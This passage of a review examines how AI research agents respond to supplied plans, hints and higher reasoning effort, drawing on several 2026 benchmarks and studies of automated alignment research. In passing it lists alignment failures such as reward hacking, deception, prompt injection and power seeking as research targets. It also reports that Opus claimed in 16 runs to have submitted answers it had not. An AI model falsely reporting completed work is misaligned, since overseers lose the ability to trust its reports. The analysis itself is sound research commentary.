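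The strategy hint mentioned short times and thermometer placement, but it didn't explain which remedy suited which flaw. The agents seem to have relied on weaker heating, the first example in the list. Changing the order of the examples would show whether they relied on it because it came first. If not, the weakness is in operationalization, because the agents had the right general strategy but couldn't turn it into the right experiment.

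### Not thinking of a strategy and being unable to use it

Psychologists studying children's memory made a similar distinction decades earlier. Brown and DeLoache (1977), in *Skills, Plans, and Self-Regulation*, describe two reasons why a child might remember a list poorly. A child with a production deficiency doesn't think to use a strategy, such as rehearsing the words, but remembers more once taught to use it. A child with a mediational deficiency uses the strategy but doesn't benefit from it.

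Opus and Sonnet had something like a production deficiency on the tasks where conductivity changed with temperature, since they succeeded almost every time once they were told the strategy. Their failures on heat loss through the sides don't clearly fit either description. They used a form of the strategy that couldn't work for that flaw, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could have carried out the right form. A more specific hint, such as telling them to run short experiments, would test that.

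Brown and DeLoache criticize experiments that record only whether a child uses the expected strategy, because these reveal little about what the other children do. For the agents, the logs provide some of this information. Without a hint, Sonnet already ran a gentle experiment in 48 runs (42%). In 37 of those, however, it based its answer on data that the simulator fitted poorly instead of relying on the gentle experiment. Its coverage across the 48 runs was only 49%.

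### Reasoning longer without a hint

Many language models now have a reasoning-effort setting, which changes how much computation they use on a task. Anthropic's Claude documentation, *Effort*, calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Higher effort can lead to more tool calls as well as longer reasoning.

Weston and colleagues reran the hint experiment's 66 tasks without hints, at higher reasoning settings. The table shows results on the tasks with missing physics, compared with the same model's results at its default setting.

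| Model | Setting | Improvement in interval score | Coverage | Typical output per run (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Default (medium) | | 62% | 3,500 |
| | High | 2.9 times | 76% | 5,100 |
| | Extra high | 28 times | 97% | 47,200 |
| | Maximum | 23 times | 93% | 75,700 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Maximum | 7.7 times | 89% | 86,100 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Maximum | 11 times | 90% | 95,800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 2.1 times | 100% | 19,200 |
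| Sonnet 4.5 | Extended thinking | None detected | 45% | 12,200 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Extra high | None detected | 17% | 20,000 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Thinking on | None detected | 21% | 8,200 |

The strategy hint improved Opus's score about as much as raising its reasoning effort one setting, from medium to high. At maximum effort, Opus's score improved 23-fold and was no longer detectably worse than Astra's at default effort, although a difference of up to a factor of about 1.3 remains possible. Opus's scores on control tasks also improved, so it wasn't just widening every range.

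The extra reasoning raised the cost of each Opus run from $0.14 at the default setting to $1.54 at extra-high, while the strategy hint only adds a paragraph to the prompt.

The older and open-weight models did not detectably improve at higher reasoning settings. Gemma wrote about ten times as much at its higher setting and did no better. The evidence is weaker for Sonnet 4.5 and Muse Glimmer, which wrote only 1.5 and 1.3 times as much, so their results hardly test the effect of longer reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B, another open-weight model, wrote about 70,000 tokens per run at its default setting, almost as many as Opus at maximum effort. Its coverage was only 38%, so long reasoning alone is not enough for high coverage.

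### Why a gain from a hint may reflect unused effort

An agent that does better with a hint may still be capable of finding the strategy itself. In the effort experiment, Opus at its default setting failed on many tasks that it could solve without help when it reasoned for longer. In the earlier model of *p* and *q*, this means that *p*, the chance of choosing a workable plan, depends on how much the language model reasons, and so does the gain from supplying a plan.

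An experimenter has to vary both the hint and the effort to distinguish missing ability from unused effort. For Opus, results are available for three of the four combinations. The figures below are average interval scores, calculated from the default score and the published improvements.

| | No hint | Strategy hint |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort | 0.77 | About 0.31 |
| Maximum effort | About 0.033 | Not tested |

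If the hint made no difference at maximum effort, its gain at default effort would mostly come from replacing reasoning that Opus could have done itself. If it still improved the score, it would be supplying something that longer reasoning doesn't. There is some room for improvement, since at maximum effort Astra scored about half as much as Opus.

In ASI-Bench, the full procedure raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 22 points at the lower reasoning setting and by almost as much, 20 points, at the higher one. But those procedures can include facts that are hard to deduce. SciResearch-Eval's strategy hint contains only general advice that a capable model could work out, so longer reasoning is more likely to replace the hint than the procedures.

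Reasoning longer also didn't lead Opus to Astra's strategy. At maximum effort, it named the missing physics in 93% of runs and based its answer on a single experiment in 99%, but it ran a gentle experiment in only 18%. It improved mostly by choosing which of its data to trust and by reporting ranges that reflected the remaining error. With the strategy hint, it ran gentle experiments almost every time but improved much less than at maximum effort, so copying Astra's most visible habit was evidently not what would help Opus most. A hint based on Opus's own successful runs might have helped more, but Weston and colleagues didn't try one.

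Anthropic's documentation similarly advises users of Opus 4.7, an earlier model, to raise the effort setting before trying to fix shallow reasoning on complex problems through the prompt.

But the highest effort setting isn't always the best measure of what a model can do. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks and found that models often failed at higher effort on tasks they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents complete by typing commands, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks at extra high effort that it had failed at high effort, but failed eight it had solved. Each task had only one run per setting, so some of these reversals are due to chance. Sun and colleagues also found that agents checked their own work more at higher effort, whether or not they succeeded.

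In SciResearch-Eval, Fable 5.2 scored 1.4 times worse at maximum effort than at default, after nearly all its runs reached the limit on how much text it could process. Opus failed to submit an answer in 33 of its 198 maximum-effort runs for the same reason, and in 16 of those it claimed to have submitted one. Doubling the limit let 22 of the 33 runs produce an answer and raised Opus's coverage to 99%.

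### How far the results extend

SciResearch-Eval covers one kind of measurement, and the average gain from the strategy hint depends on which flaws its designers included. If more of the samples had conductivity that changed with temperature, the same hint would have looked much more effective. In another field, one simple adjustment might solve most problems or almost none.

The strategy also came from another model's successful runs, not from a human expert. The experiment shows that the Claude 5.5 models can follow it in part, but not whether other advice would work better. A physicist might have explained how to recognize each flaw and which experiment to run in response. Weston and colleagues gave hints only to models that also improved with longer reasoning, so we don't know whether the strategy would help a model that didn't, such as Gemma.

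There is no human baseline either, so it is unclear how often an expert with the same simulator and four experiments would notice the missing physics, or how much the same hint would help. Weston and colleagues have released an interface for people to attempt the tasks, but they caution that comparing people with agents would need care. People would see graphs of the data, where a patterned misfit may be easier to notice than in the summaries that agents receive.

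## Human ideas, or only a research question: two studies of 2026 agents

The strategy hint in SciResearch-Eval came from another language model's runs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) collected ideas from human experts and used some as starting points for agents running Claude Opus 4.8. (This is not the group behind ScienceAgentBench.) In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the same language model only a research question, with no expert idea or score to aim at.

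### Ten alignment failures

An alignment failure is behaviour that a model's developers don't want, such as lying under pressure. Chen and colleagues, who worked with Anthropic, chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure. For each one, agents had to find a training method that reduced the failure in a small open model. The last column shows how much of the gap to a perfect score the agents' best method closed, according to the study's original version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

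| Failure | Unwanted behaviour | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
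| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a supplied source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
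| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the score is the geometric mean of the gaps closed on them. A method must therefore improve every benchmark to score above zero. It also scores zero if it significantly lowers the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or instruction following.

Five agents worked on a failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Before they began, four other agents surveyed the published literature. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, so the agents typically tried more than 150 methods in a run.

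### Thirty ideas from 28 researchers

Each of the 28 human researchers had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training objective, the data sources and how to generate the data. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the idea, but the concept had to be their own. A second expert reviewed each submission. The 30 accepted ideas covered seven of the ten failures.

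Chen and colleagues implemented each of the researchers' ideas themselves, trained the model three times with different random seeds, and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero.

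The size of the agents' lead depends on which human ideas are compared. For deception, Anthropic compares an 85% average for the agents' best methods with a 20% average for six human ideas, which sets the agents' best attempts against people's typical ones. Anthropic also says the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put the best human idea at roughly 60% to 70%.

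For deception, the best human idea and the agents' winning method also had the same core, which was to train the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives to a plain question. The human proposal concentrated the training on prompts where the model had given in. The agents' method added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements without contradicting everything. The agents' advantage seems to have come from refining an idea that a person also had.

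Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, mainly because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 noisy measurements. If 150 methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 8 points better than it was. The participants also may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, who might have produced better ideas with more time and resources. Chen and colleagues think the results support a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

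### Starting a run from a human idea

The closest equivalent to a supplied plan was a separate experiment with 60 runs on the same seven failures. In 30 runs, the agents received one human idea in full. They had to implement it faithfully first and then improve it, but after a fair trial they could abandon it if another method clearly worked better. In the other 30, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well.

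Giving each agent in a team a different idea didn't help either. For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues ran seven teams with no human idea, seven with one idea shared by all five agents, and seven with five different ideas. The teams without a human idea finished highest on average, but the differences were within the margin of error. The five different ideas made the early attempts more varied, but within about 20 methods the agents converged on the same kind of solution.

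A long search can hide the value of a good idea. Suppose each of an agent's own proposals has a 3% chance of working. The chance that at least one of 150 works is

1 − 0.97¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.99.

A human idea that was certain to work would raise the chance of success by 97 percentage points if the agent had one attempt, but by only 1 point if it had 150. If the human ideas had been that good, the agents given them should have been ahead early on. In the jailbreak experiment, they had no detectable lead at any stage, so the human ideas were probably not much better than the agents' own first attempts.

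This makes the zero gain hard to interpret as a measure of planning. Nobody had tested these ideas before the study, whereas the hints in InnovatorBench described methods that had already worked. An agent may gain nothing from a supplied plan either because it already plans well or because the plan is poor. All the agents also read the same literature survey, so even the runs without a human idea had access to many published ideas. The experiment tests whether one more suggestion from a person helps agents that already have the literature, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether human ideas help in general.

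The choice of method affected the score. On sycophancy, agents with no restrictions closed 26.4% of the gap. Agents that could use only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, closed 4.5%, even though they could construct any examples they liked. When they could also train the model to stay close to the outputs of a frozen copy of itself, they closed 18.7%. Each figure comes from one run, but the differences are large. The agents therefore seem to have gained little from human ideas because they could find effective methods without them, not because any method would have worked.

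### Vague directions and fixed workflows

An earlier project by an overlapping group found that agents did benefit from different starting points. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the task of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The score, like the speedrun's FSR, is the share of a gap that the agent closes. It is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it matches a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four published methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

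Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or changing how much weight each training example receives. Without these directions, a second team of nine improved more slowly and finished lower. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that this second team scored a little under 0.7, almost triple the human score. The undirected agents quickly settled on similar ideas, such as training the strong model on its own predictions.

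The assigned directions contained very little expertise, and their main effect was to spread the agents out. The gain from them doesn't show that any one agent chose badly, since self-training may be a sensible first choice for a single agent but is wasteful when nine agents choose it at once.

More detailed guidance made results worse during development. Wen and colleagues tried a fixed workflow in which agents proposed ideas, made a plan, wrote the code, ran a quick test, trained the model and analysed the results. Agents did worse with this workflow than without it, because it made them start full training before checking whether an idea's main assumption held. Without it, they first ran experiments that needed little compute. The team also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, which led to much worse results. Many ideas that sounded well founded didn't work, and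 agents that committed to them wasted computing time. Both findings come from development logs, and the team did not confirm them at full scale.

It isn't clear why different directions helped here but different human ideas didn't help on jailbreaks. Wen and colleagues' directions kept the agents' ideas varied, while the variety from the human ideas soon disappeared. The later agents also ran on a newer model and had a literature survey. On the weak-to-strong task, Wen and colleagues compared only one team with directions and one without, so chance may explain part of that difference.

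### Two research questions without a score

In both Anthropic projects, the agents got a score showing whether each idea had worked. Kirgis and colleagues provided no such score in what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public and had the paper's authors grade the result. The agent couldn't find the answer online, and the graders had spent months on the question.

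They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first paper's research question was how the personas a language model can adopt are structured and how well developers can control them. The second paper's question was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for tables was built to handle. Neither question suggested a promising approach. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, for six days, with $3,000 for model use, additional credit for GPUs and full access to the web.

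The agents did all the engineering the research required. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and request a more readable draft. In a survey before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

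The authors nevertheless rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper received 2 and the paper on tabular data received 1. The reviewers criticized the choice of data and experiments, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and dense writing, but found a few minor results interesting.

### Sorting the five failure modes

Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures in the agents' logs. The grouping in the first column is not theirs.

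| Stage | Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of direction | Poor judgment about what makes research publishable | The agents settled on a direction early, on the strength of hand-picked or synthetic data |
| Reaction to results | Uncreative responses to flaws in the research design | When AI reviewers criticized a draft, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments |
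| Reaction to results | Failure to back out of dead ends | The agent working on tabular data rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never started afresh |
| Execution | Poor awareness of resources | Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent |
| Execution | Instruction drift, or losing track of instructions over a long run | Both papers exceeded the page limit |

The boundaries between these failures are blurry. Choosing inadequate data is partly a failure of operationalization, and an agent that misjudges how much time remains may give up on a good direction too soon.

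The main problem came after the agents' first ideas. Both sets of authors said the initial hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, but the agents abandoned these hypotheses after small, weak tests. The personas agent had planned to spend up to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours, when the first method gave some positive results. David Africa, one of that paper's authors, said the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

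The other agent failed to build a detector from the model's internal signals and concluded that such signals offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap." The agent's own AI reviewer had made a similar criticism, but among many minor ones, and the agent gave them all about the same weight. The instructions may have contributed, because they required a paper and didn't let the agent report failure.

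Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw most of the same failures. This agent did find a dataset with a real change in the data, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, which left little for testing its chosen method at a larger scale. Longer reasoning didn't solve the problem either, since earlier trials of Opus 4.8 without reasoning had produced worse literature reviews and writing but the same five failures.

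### The missing condition

These results suggest that planning limits the agents more than engineering does. The agents could run the experiments they designed, they had money left, and the reviewers objected to which experiments they ran rather than how many. But no agent received the authors' plan, so the study provides only the unaided score, *s*₀, in the model of *p* and *q*, and the gain from a plan can't be calculated.

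We can't infer the missing *q* from the engineering the agents completed. They carried out small experiments of their own design, while the authors' training runs used far more GPU time and may have been harder to manage. On InnovatorBench, an agent that could carry out its own simple methods often failed with the reference solution. An Opus 4.8 agent with the authors' plan might likewise have produced a worse paper, or run a good experiment and explained it poorly.

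The missing condition would keep the model, scaffold, budget and research question the same and add the authors' plan without their results. Giving it in stages would show more:

- The authors' main hypothesis alone would test the choice of direction. It would probably add little, because the agents' first hypotheses were already similar.
- The full experimental design, with datasets, comparisons and sample sizes, would test whether the agents failed because they chose weak tests. If the papers were still poor, the problem would lie in carrying out the design, interpreting the results or writing them up.
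- The full design plus the authors' advice after each major result would test the reaction to results.

Grading would need to change too. The authors already knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might favour one that followed their own plan. Independent experts who didn't know which agents had received a plan would better judge how much it helped, although they would know less about the research question.

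The experiment would also need a new paper, because the personas paper is now public and an agent with web access could look up its results. Five unaided runs and five at each of the three stages could cost up to $60,000 in model use for one new paper, before any spending on GPUs, and experts would have to review the 20 resulting papers.

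## How the tests agree, differ and can mislead

The experiments so far differ in what the plan specified, who wrote it and how strong the agent was. Each test in the table has its own scale, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Supplied plan | Who wrote it | Models | Unaided score | Score with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Three descriptions of the next record | DeepSeek-R1, with corrections by Zhao and colleagues | o3-mini | At most 20% of the human speedup | 46% |
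| RExBench | Location hint | Edwards and colleagues | The six models in the main experiment and Claude 4.5 Opus, all in OpenHands | 19.6% of attempts | 30.3% |
| InnovatorBench | Reference solution | Wu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.0 points | 13.9 points |
| ResearchGym | Core idea of the paper's method | The benchmark's designers | GPT-5 | 0.39 of the paper's result | 0.53 |
| MLRC-Bench | Ideas from leading papers and entrants | Researchers and competitors | GPT-4o | 5.4% of the gap to the top entry | 3.5% |
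| Programming contests | Editorial | Problem setters and testers | 19 models | 23.2% of problems | 37.7% |
| ASI-Bench, method | Description of a suitable method | Experts working with Zhou and colleagues | 18 configurations | 26.6 points | 29.1 points |
| ASI-Bench, procedure | Every step and setting | The same experts | 18 configurations | 26.6 points | 50.9 points |
| SciResearch-Eval | One-paragraph strategy | The benchmark's designers, from another model's runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.77 (lower is better) | About 0.31 |
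| Alignment failures | Research idea | Safety researchers | Claude Opus 4.8 | About equal | About equal |
| Unpublished NeurIPS questions | None | | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6 | Not tested |

The tests all show that a plan is not enough. On those where a full score has a clear meaning, agents given a plan still missed about half the marks or more. Results differ on whether a plan helps at all. Giving agents a full procedure nearly doubled their average score on ASI-Bench, but giving them the reference solution cut their average on InnovatorBench by more than 40%.

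### Where planning ends

In the model from the first section, *p* is the chance that an agent chooses a workable plan and *q* is the chance that it carries one out. Whichever is lower limits the agent more. Most of these tests award partial credit, so the estimates below are only rough guides to these probabilities.

| Test | *p* | *q* | Weaker ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | At most 0.43 | 0.46 | Planning, narrowly |
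| RExBench | 0.65 | 0.30 | Implementation |
| ResearchGym | 0.74 | 0.53 | Implementation |
| Programming contests | 0.62 | 0.38 | Implementation |
| ASI-Bench, method | 0.91 | 0.29 | Implementation |
| ASI-Bench, procedure | 0.52 | 0.51 | Almost equal |
| InnovatorBench | 1.73 | 0.14 | The model fails |
| MLRC-Bench | 1.54 | 0.04 | The model fails |

The two ASI-Bench rows describe the same agents on the same tasks. Implementation looks far weaker than planning if planning ends once the agent has a method, but the two abilities are almost equal if planning also includes operationalization.

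ASI-Bench has enough levels to estimate the three stages separately. The B3 score divided by the B2 score gives an estimate for choosing a method, B2 divided by B1 for operationalization, and B1 divided by 100 for implementation. The table applies this to Zhou and colleagues' published scores.

| Configuration | Choosing a method | Operationalization | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 18 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
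| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (ultra), Codex | 1.04 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Kimi K2.7, Kimi Code | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

In these estimates, agents are on average slightly weaker at implementation than at operationalization, because the estimates also count the points that agents lost with full guidance. Zhou and colleagues call operationalization the primary bottleneck.

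Implementation is the weakest stage in 13 of the 18 configurations. Operationalization is the weakest in the other five, which include the three with the highest B1 scores. Operationalization may therefore limit the best implementers more than the others. But part of this pattern could be an artefact, because a high B1 score raises the estimate for implementation and lowers the one for operationalization, even if the score is high by luck.

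A small change in scoring could also reverse a close result. Suppose every ASI-Bench agent earned 10 points for submitting files in the right format. Without those points, the unaided score would be 16.62 out of 90, and the score with the full procedure would be 40.91. *p* would fall to 0.41 and *q* to 0.45, making planning the weaker ability.

On InnovatorBench and MLRC-Bench, *p* exceeds 1, probably because the agents' own methods were easier to carry out than the supplied ones.

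The programming contests fit the model best because their scores are pass rates on single attempts. Implementation (*q*) is weaker than planning (*p*) at every level of difficulty, with *p* and *q* at 0.69 and 0.60 on the easiest third of problems, 0.57 and 0.39 on the middle third, and 0.48 and 0.17 on the hardest. Mixing easy and hard problems therefore doesn't explain why implementation is weaker on average. But the pattern doesn't hold for every model, as planning is weaker for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60 and 0.72) and, very slightly, for GPT-5 (0.81 and 0.83).

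### Scoring the plan itself: Idea2Plan

All these estimates of an agent's planning quality are based on its final results. In *Idea2Plan*, Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025) graded written plans directly, without having them carried out. They asked language models to turn a research idea into a plan covering the introduction, key literature, methods, initial experiments, and resources and ethics.

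The ideas came from the abstracts of 200 papers selected for special presentation at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. For each paper, Huang and colleagues used a language model to extract the original research plan, then generated yes/no questions about what any reasonable plan for the idea should include. They scored each plan by calculating the percentage of questions it satisfied in each of five sections and averaging the five percentages.

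One of the papers studies whether jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's refusals, produce good answers. Its method is to train models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, apply jailbreaks and measure how much accuracy falls. GPT-5's plan satisfied one grading question because it included training on example refusals. It failed another because it didn't analyse whether accuracy fell more on harder questions.

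The table shows scores when the models received only a one-line instruction and the section titles.

| Model | Key literature | Methods | Initial experiments | Average of five sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.7 | 70.9 | 56.7 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 65.9 | 51.6 | 56.7 |
| o4-mini | 29.1 | 50.2 | 39.1 | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1 | 37.0 | 28.7 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.4 | 34.2 | 28.9 | 34.9 |

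These results support treating operationalization as a separate weakness. Although the models already had the idea, even GPT-5's plans missed 29% of the points about methods and 43% of those about experiments. All eight models that Huang and colleagues tested scored lower on experiments than on methods. The researchers who wrote the unpublished NeurIPS papers also criticized the agents' choice of data and experiments.

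Idea2Plan covers only the early part of operationalization, so a plan that scores well may still lack the settings that ASI-Bench's full procedures provide. The score also measures how much of the expected content a plan includes, not whether the plan would work. If an experiment depended on ten choices and a model got each one right 71% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all ten right about 3% of the time. Real plans can tolerate some omissions, but a plan that scores 71% could still have a much lower chance of working.

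Longer plans can also score higher. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini both improved when Huang and colleagues allowed them longer plans, though GPT-5 still scored higher than both, even when it had to be brief. Because the questions come from one paper's plan, a sound alternative plan may lose points. Eight experts gave the questions average ratings of at least 4 out of 5 in every section, but each expert checked only one paper. The automatic grader, o4-mini, agreed closely with human graders on a separate set of ten plans.

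Giving models up to three relevant earlier papers, chosen in advance, raised every model's average score, and mid-tier models such as GPT-4.1 benefited most. Letting GPT-5 search for papers itself made no difference to its score. Some models followed irrelevant search results, so part of the difficulty was choosing what to read.

A useful next step would be to have one agent carry out both GPT-5's plan and the original paper's plan for the same idea. The difference in results would show how much the weaknesses in GPT-5's plan matter in practice.

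### Biases in the comparison and how to reduce them

A plan that also helps with coding can make an agent's planning look weaker than it is. For example, an agent with a *p* of 0.50 and a *q* of 0.40 has an unaided score of 0.20. If the supplied plan contains enough coding help to raise *q* to 0.50, the score with the plan is 0.50. The formula then gives a *p* of 0.40, and planning wrongly appears to be the weaker ability. ASI-Bench's B1 prompt has this risk because Zhou and colleagues wrote some of its formulas almost as Python code. The problem can be remedied by adding a condition in which the agent receives the coding help without the plan.

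A plan can also include facts that the agent could otherwise learn only by investigating. In *Memphis* (2026), a practical project rather than a research task, a hint raised an agent's average output in a simulation from 1.0 to 9.2 lamps per trial. The hint identified suppliers and people who could do the wiring. It also included advice that phone stands work well, which helped correct a mistake in judgment. Without the hint, the agent rejected folding stands because it compared their price with that of an electrical part instead of the budget. Supplying the facts and the advice separately would show how much each contributed.

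Scoring agents against a reference solution tends to exaggerate the gain from plans or hints, because it can reject reasonable choices made by an unaided agent. On RExBench tasks whose results vary between runs, an agent's results must fall within two standard deviations of the average from five runs of the reference solution. Edwards and colleagues found no correct solutions outside these ranges. However, they had already reduced the risk by specifying details such as which software package to use for calculating a correlation, and this also leaves the unaided agent with fewer decisions.

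A better test uses a score that any sound method can achieve and checks separately whether the agent followed the plan. The speedrun scores only training time. Zhao and colleagues then compared the agents' code with the human solutions and found that scripts closer to those solutions tended to recover more of the speedup. The correlation was modest, but it suggests that the hints helped partly by leading agents to the intended change.

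A model that already knows the published method gains less from a plan, so its planning looks stronger than it would on a new problem. Researchers have tried to prevent this in several ways:

- Edwards and colleagues keep their reference solutions in private repositories on Bitbucket, because developers have used code from GitHub to train language models.
- Huang and colleagues excluded papers that were online before the models' training data ended. When they allowed searches, they also blocked the original paper and every paper that cites it.
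- Wu and colleagues deleted the history of code changes from each InnovatorBench project and turned off web access for most kinds of task.

Wu and colleagues gave agents web access on the data construction and augmentation tasks, so an unaided agent could have found the original method online. This might explain part of the negative gain on those tasks, but not the similar result on data filtering, where agents had no web access. Experimenters could ask the model to name the solution before each run and separately analyse the tasks it recognizes.

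Researchers usually revise a plan as results come in, but most of these experiments supply a fixed plan at the start. If the plan runs into an obstacle, an agent that keeps following it will score badly, and the experiment will understate the value of good planning. An experiment with a fixed plan can also overstate the gain from a good initial idea, because an agent that knows an approach works doesn't have to judge whether to abandon it.

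Wu and colleagues' software could help separate these effects because it saves snapshots of a run and can continue from any of them along several branches. An experimenter could supply the plan in one branch of a half-finished run and nothing in another, then repeat the comparison at different points in the run. A third branch with only an instruction to keep improving, as in the MLE-Ideator experiment, would control for encouragement.

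Finally, in every test that measured a gain, the agent was given its goal. An agent with poor judgment about which questions deserve study loses no points, so the results leave out much of what it takes to set a research direction. The benchmarks built from published papers also use projects that succeeded, so the agent never has to recognize a question that leads nowhere. Testing how well agents choose questions would require giving them a broad field, with and without an expert's chosen question, and having reviewers grade the work without knowing which agents had help.

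### The case that direction-setting limits agents most

The best evidence for this view comes from 2026 agents that could do the engineering but produced weak research. Claude Opus 4.8 completed hundreds of experiments on the unpublished NeurIPS questions and had most of its budget left, but expert reviewers rejected both papers. In the optimizer contest, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 beat the human record when it could build on other people's submissions, but neither it nor the GPT-5.5 agent improved on the baseline when each idea had to be new.

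Supporters of this view can also discount the small gain from ASI-Bench's methods. B3 already states the goal and the required outputs, and choosing a method is a narrow part of setting a research direction. An agent could choose methods well and still be unable to find a question worth 60 pages of calculations.

No experiment has produced a large gain by giving a capable agent a better direction. Human ideas for reducing alignment failures made no detectable difference, although better ideas might have. The NeurIPS agents' first hypotheses were reasonable, so their main difficulty seems to have been designing tests and judging the results.

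### The case for operationalization and implementation

Agents have often failed even when the experimenters chose the direction and method for them, so a better choice of direction could not have prevented these failures. Given a description of a working method, agents scored far below the reference solution on InnovatorBench, beat no baseline on ResearchGym, and recovered at most about a tenth of the speedup from a known change to the speedrun's attention code.

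ASI-Bench extends this evidence to 2026 models, which gained almost ten times as much from the full procedure as from the method. Together with the Idea2Plan scores, this is strong evidence that agents have trouble working out the details of an approach. The evidence for weak coding is older, since the speedrun, RExBench, InnovatorBench and ResearchGym hint experiments all used models released by the end of 2025. Agents on RExBench also couldn't run their code before submitting it.

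### Changes between model generations

Newer models don't all improve at the same stage. Zhou and colleagues tested four pairs of older and newer models, each pair in the same scaffold.

| Older and newer model | No guidance (B3) | Full procedure (B1) | Gain from the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 → Opus 5 | 31.7 → 40.7 | 52.5 → 72.3 | 20.8 → 31.6 |
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol (both xhigh) | 29.3 → 40.9 | 57.6 → 62.8 | 28.3 → 21.9 |
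| GLM-5.2 → GLM-5.3 | 30.3 → 33.1 | 54.0 → 63.1 | 23.7 → 30.0 |
| Kimi K2.7 → Kimi K3 (both in Claude Code) | 19.8 → 27.8 | 44.4 → 55.8 | 24.7 → 28.0 |

Compared with no guidance, the full procedure raised the newer model's score more than the older model's in three of the four pairs. The exception was GPT-5.6 Sol, which gained less than the older model in its pair. Some scores varied by several points between runs, and Claude Opus 5 had only one run, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

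A newer model can show a larger gain without planning worse. In the model of *p* and *q*, the gain equals *q*(1 − *p*). If *p* stays at 0.60 while *q* rises from 0.50 to 0.70, the gain grows from 0.20 to 0.28, because a better implementer can make more use of a good plan. For the Kimi models, *p* rose from 0.44 to 0.50 as the gain increased. For Claude Opus, *p* fell slightly, from 0.60 to 0.56, while *q* rose from 0.52 to 0.72. The weaker ability therefore changed from implementation in Opus 4.8 to planning, including operationalization, in Opus 5.
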